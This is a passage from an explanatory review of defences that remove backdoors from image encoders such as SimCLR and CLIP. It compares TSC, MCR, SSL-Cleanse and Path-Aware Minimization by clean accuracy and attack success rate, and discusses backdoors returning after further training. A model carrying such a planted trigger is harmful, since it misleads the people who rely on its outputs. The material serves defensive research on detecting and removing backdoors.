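| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.1 / 98.8 | 75.5 / 0.5 | 77.6 / 1.7 |
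| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 63.1 / 98.7 | 57.4 / 65.6 | 64.1 / 10.3 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | STL10 | 94.9 / 99.0 | 90.2 / 2.1 | 87.0 / 3.1 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | GTSRB | 75.9 / 99.8 | 72.4 / 0.1 | 69.5 / 6.5 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | SVHN | 72.6 / 99.2 | 71.3 / 34.2 | 66.4 / 3.6 |
| CLIP | STL10 | 97.1 / 99.3 | 96.4 / 99.9 | 94.2 / 0.7 |
| CLIP | Food101 | 72.6 / 97.9 | 72.4 / 96.6 | 69.3 / 1.0 |

MCR works well on four of the six SimCLR tasks, and it beats TSC on both measures on two of them, STL10 and GTSRB with the ImageNet encoder. MCR can therefore work even when it is restricted to one model. The SimCLR curves used a different optimiser and loss from the classifiers, which may have moved them farther from the original weights, but the paper doesn't test this. SSL-Cleanse (2024), a repair designed for encoders that first tries to reconstruct the trigger, succeeded on all six tasks, with ASRs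 similar to TSC's.

MCR had almost no effect on CLIP. TSC reduced the ASR to below 2% on STL10, Food101 and Pascal VOC 2007, both with an added classifier and with captions. TSC was less successful on two other tasks. On GTSRB with an added classifier, the ASR was 5.3%. On CIFAR-10 with captions, the ASR fell to 1.3%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 70.0% to 41.6%.

This loss may come from the repair data. CLIP's training set isn't public, so Peng and colleagues used MS-COCO, a collection of about 120,000 captioned everyday photographs. They suggest that training on it made CLIP forget features useful for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Accuracy rose on Pascal VOC, whose pictures resemble those in MS-COCO.

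The CLIP curves also had very little training. Each was trained for two passes over the data in batches of 32,768, or roughly 7 updates (37 if each of the five captions per picture counts separately). MCR starts from the straight line between two similar networks, and so few updates may hardly have moved it, which could partly explain its failure on CLIP. Surprisingly, TSC restored most of a network's accuracy in just as few updates after joining mismatched neurons, and the paper doesn't explain how.

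### Repaired models that remain close to the original

A year before TSC, Min and colleagues had also concluded that the backdoor returns so easily with further training because some repairs leave the network too close to the backdoored one. Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, takes its gradients at W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖, where W is the current network, W₀ is the backdoored one and ρ is the length of the step towards it. This pushes the repair to work closer to W₀, so the final network ends up farther from the region where the backdoor works. A larger ρ gives more protection against relapse but lowers clean accuracy, and the defender can choose ρ by setting a minimum clean accuracy. After the relapse test, the average ASR was about 1% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The repair had lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and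 5 on Tiny-ImageNet. Unlike Path-Aware Minimization, TSC doesn't need reconstructed triggers. But Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor returns after TSC, so a low ASR may overstate how thoroughly it removes the backdoor.
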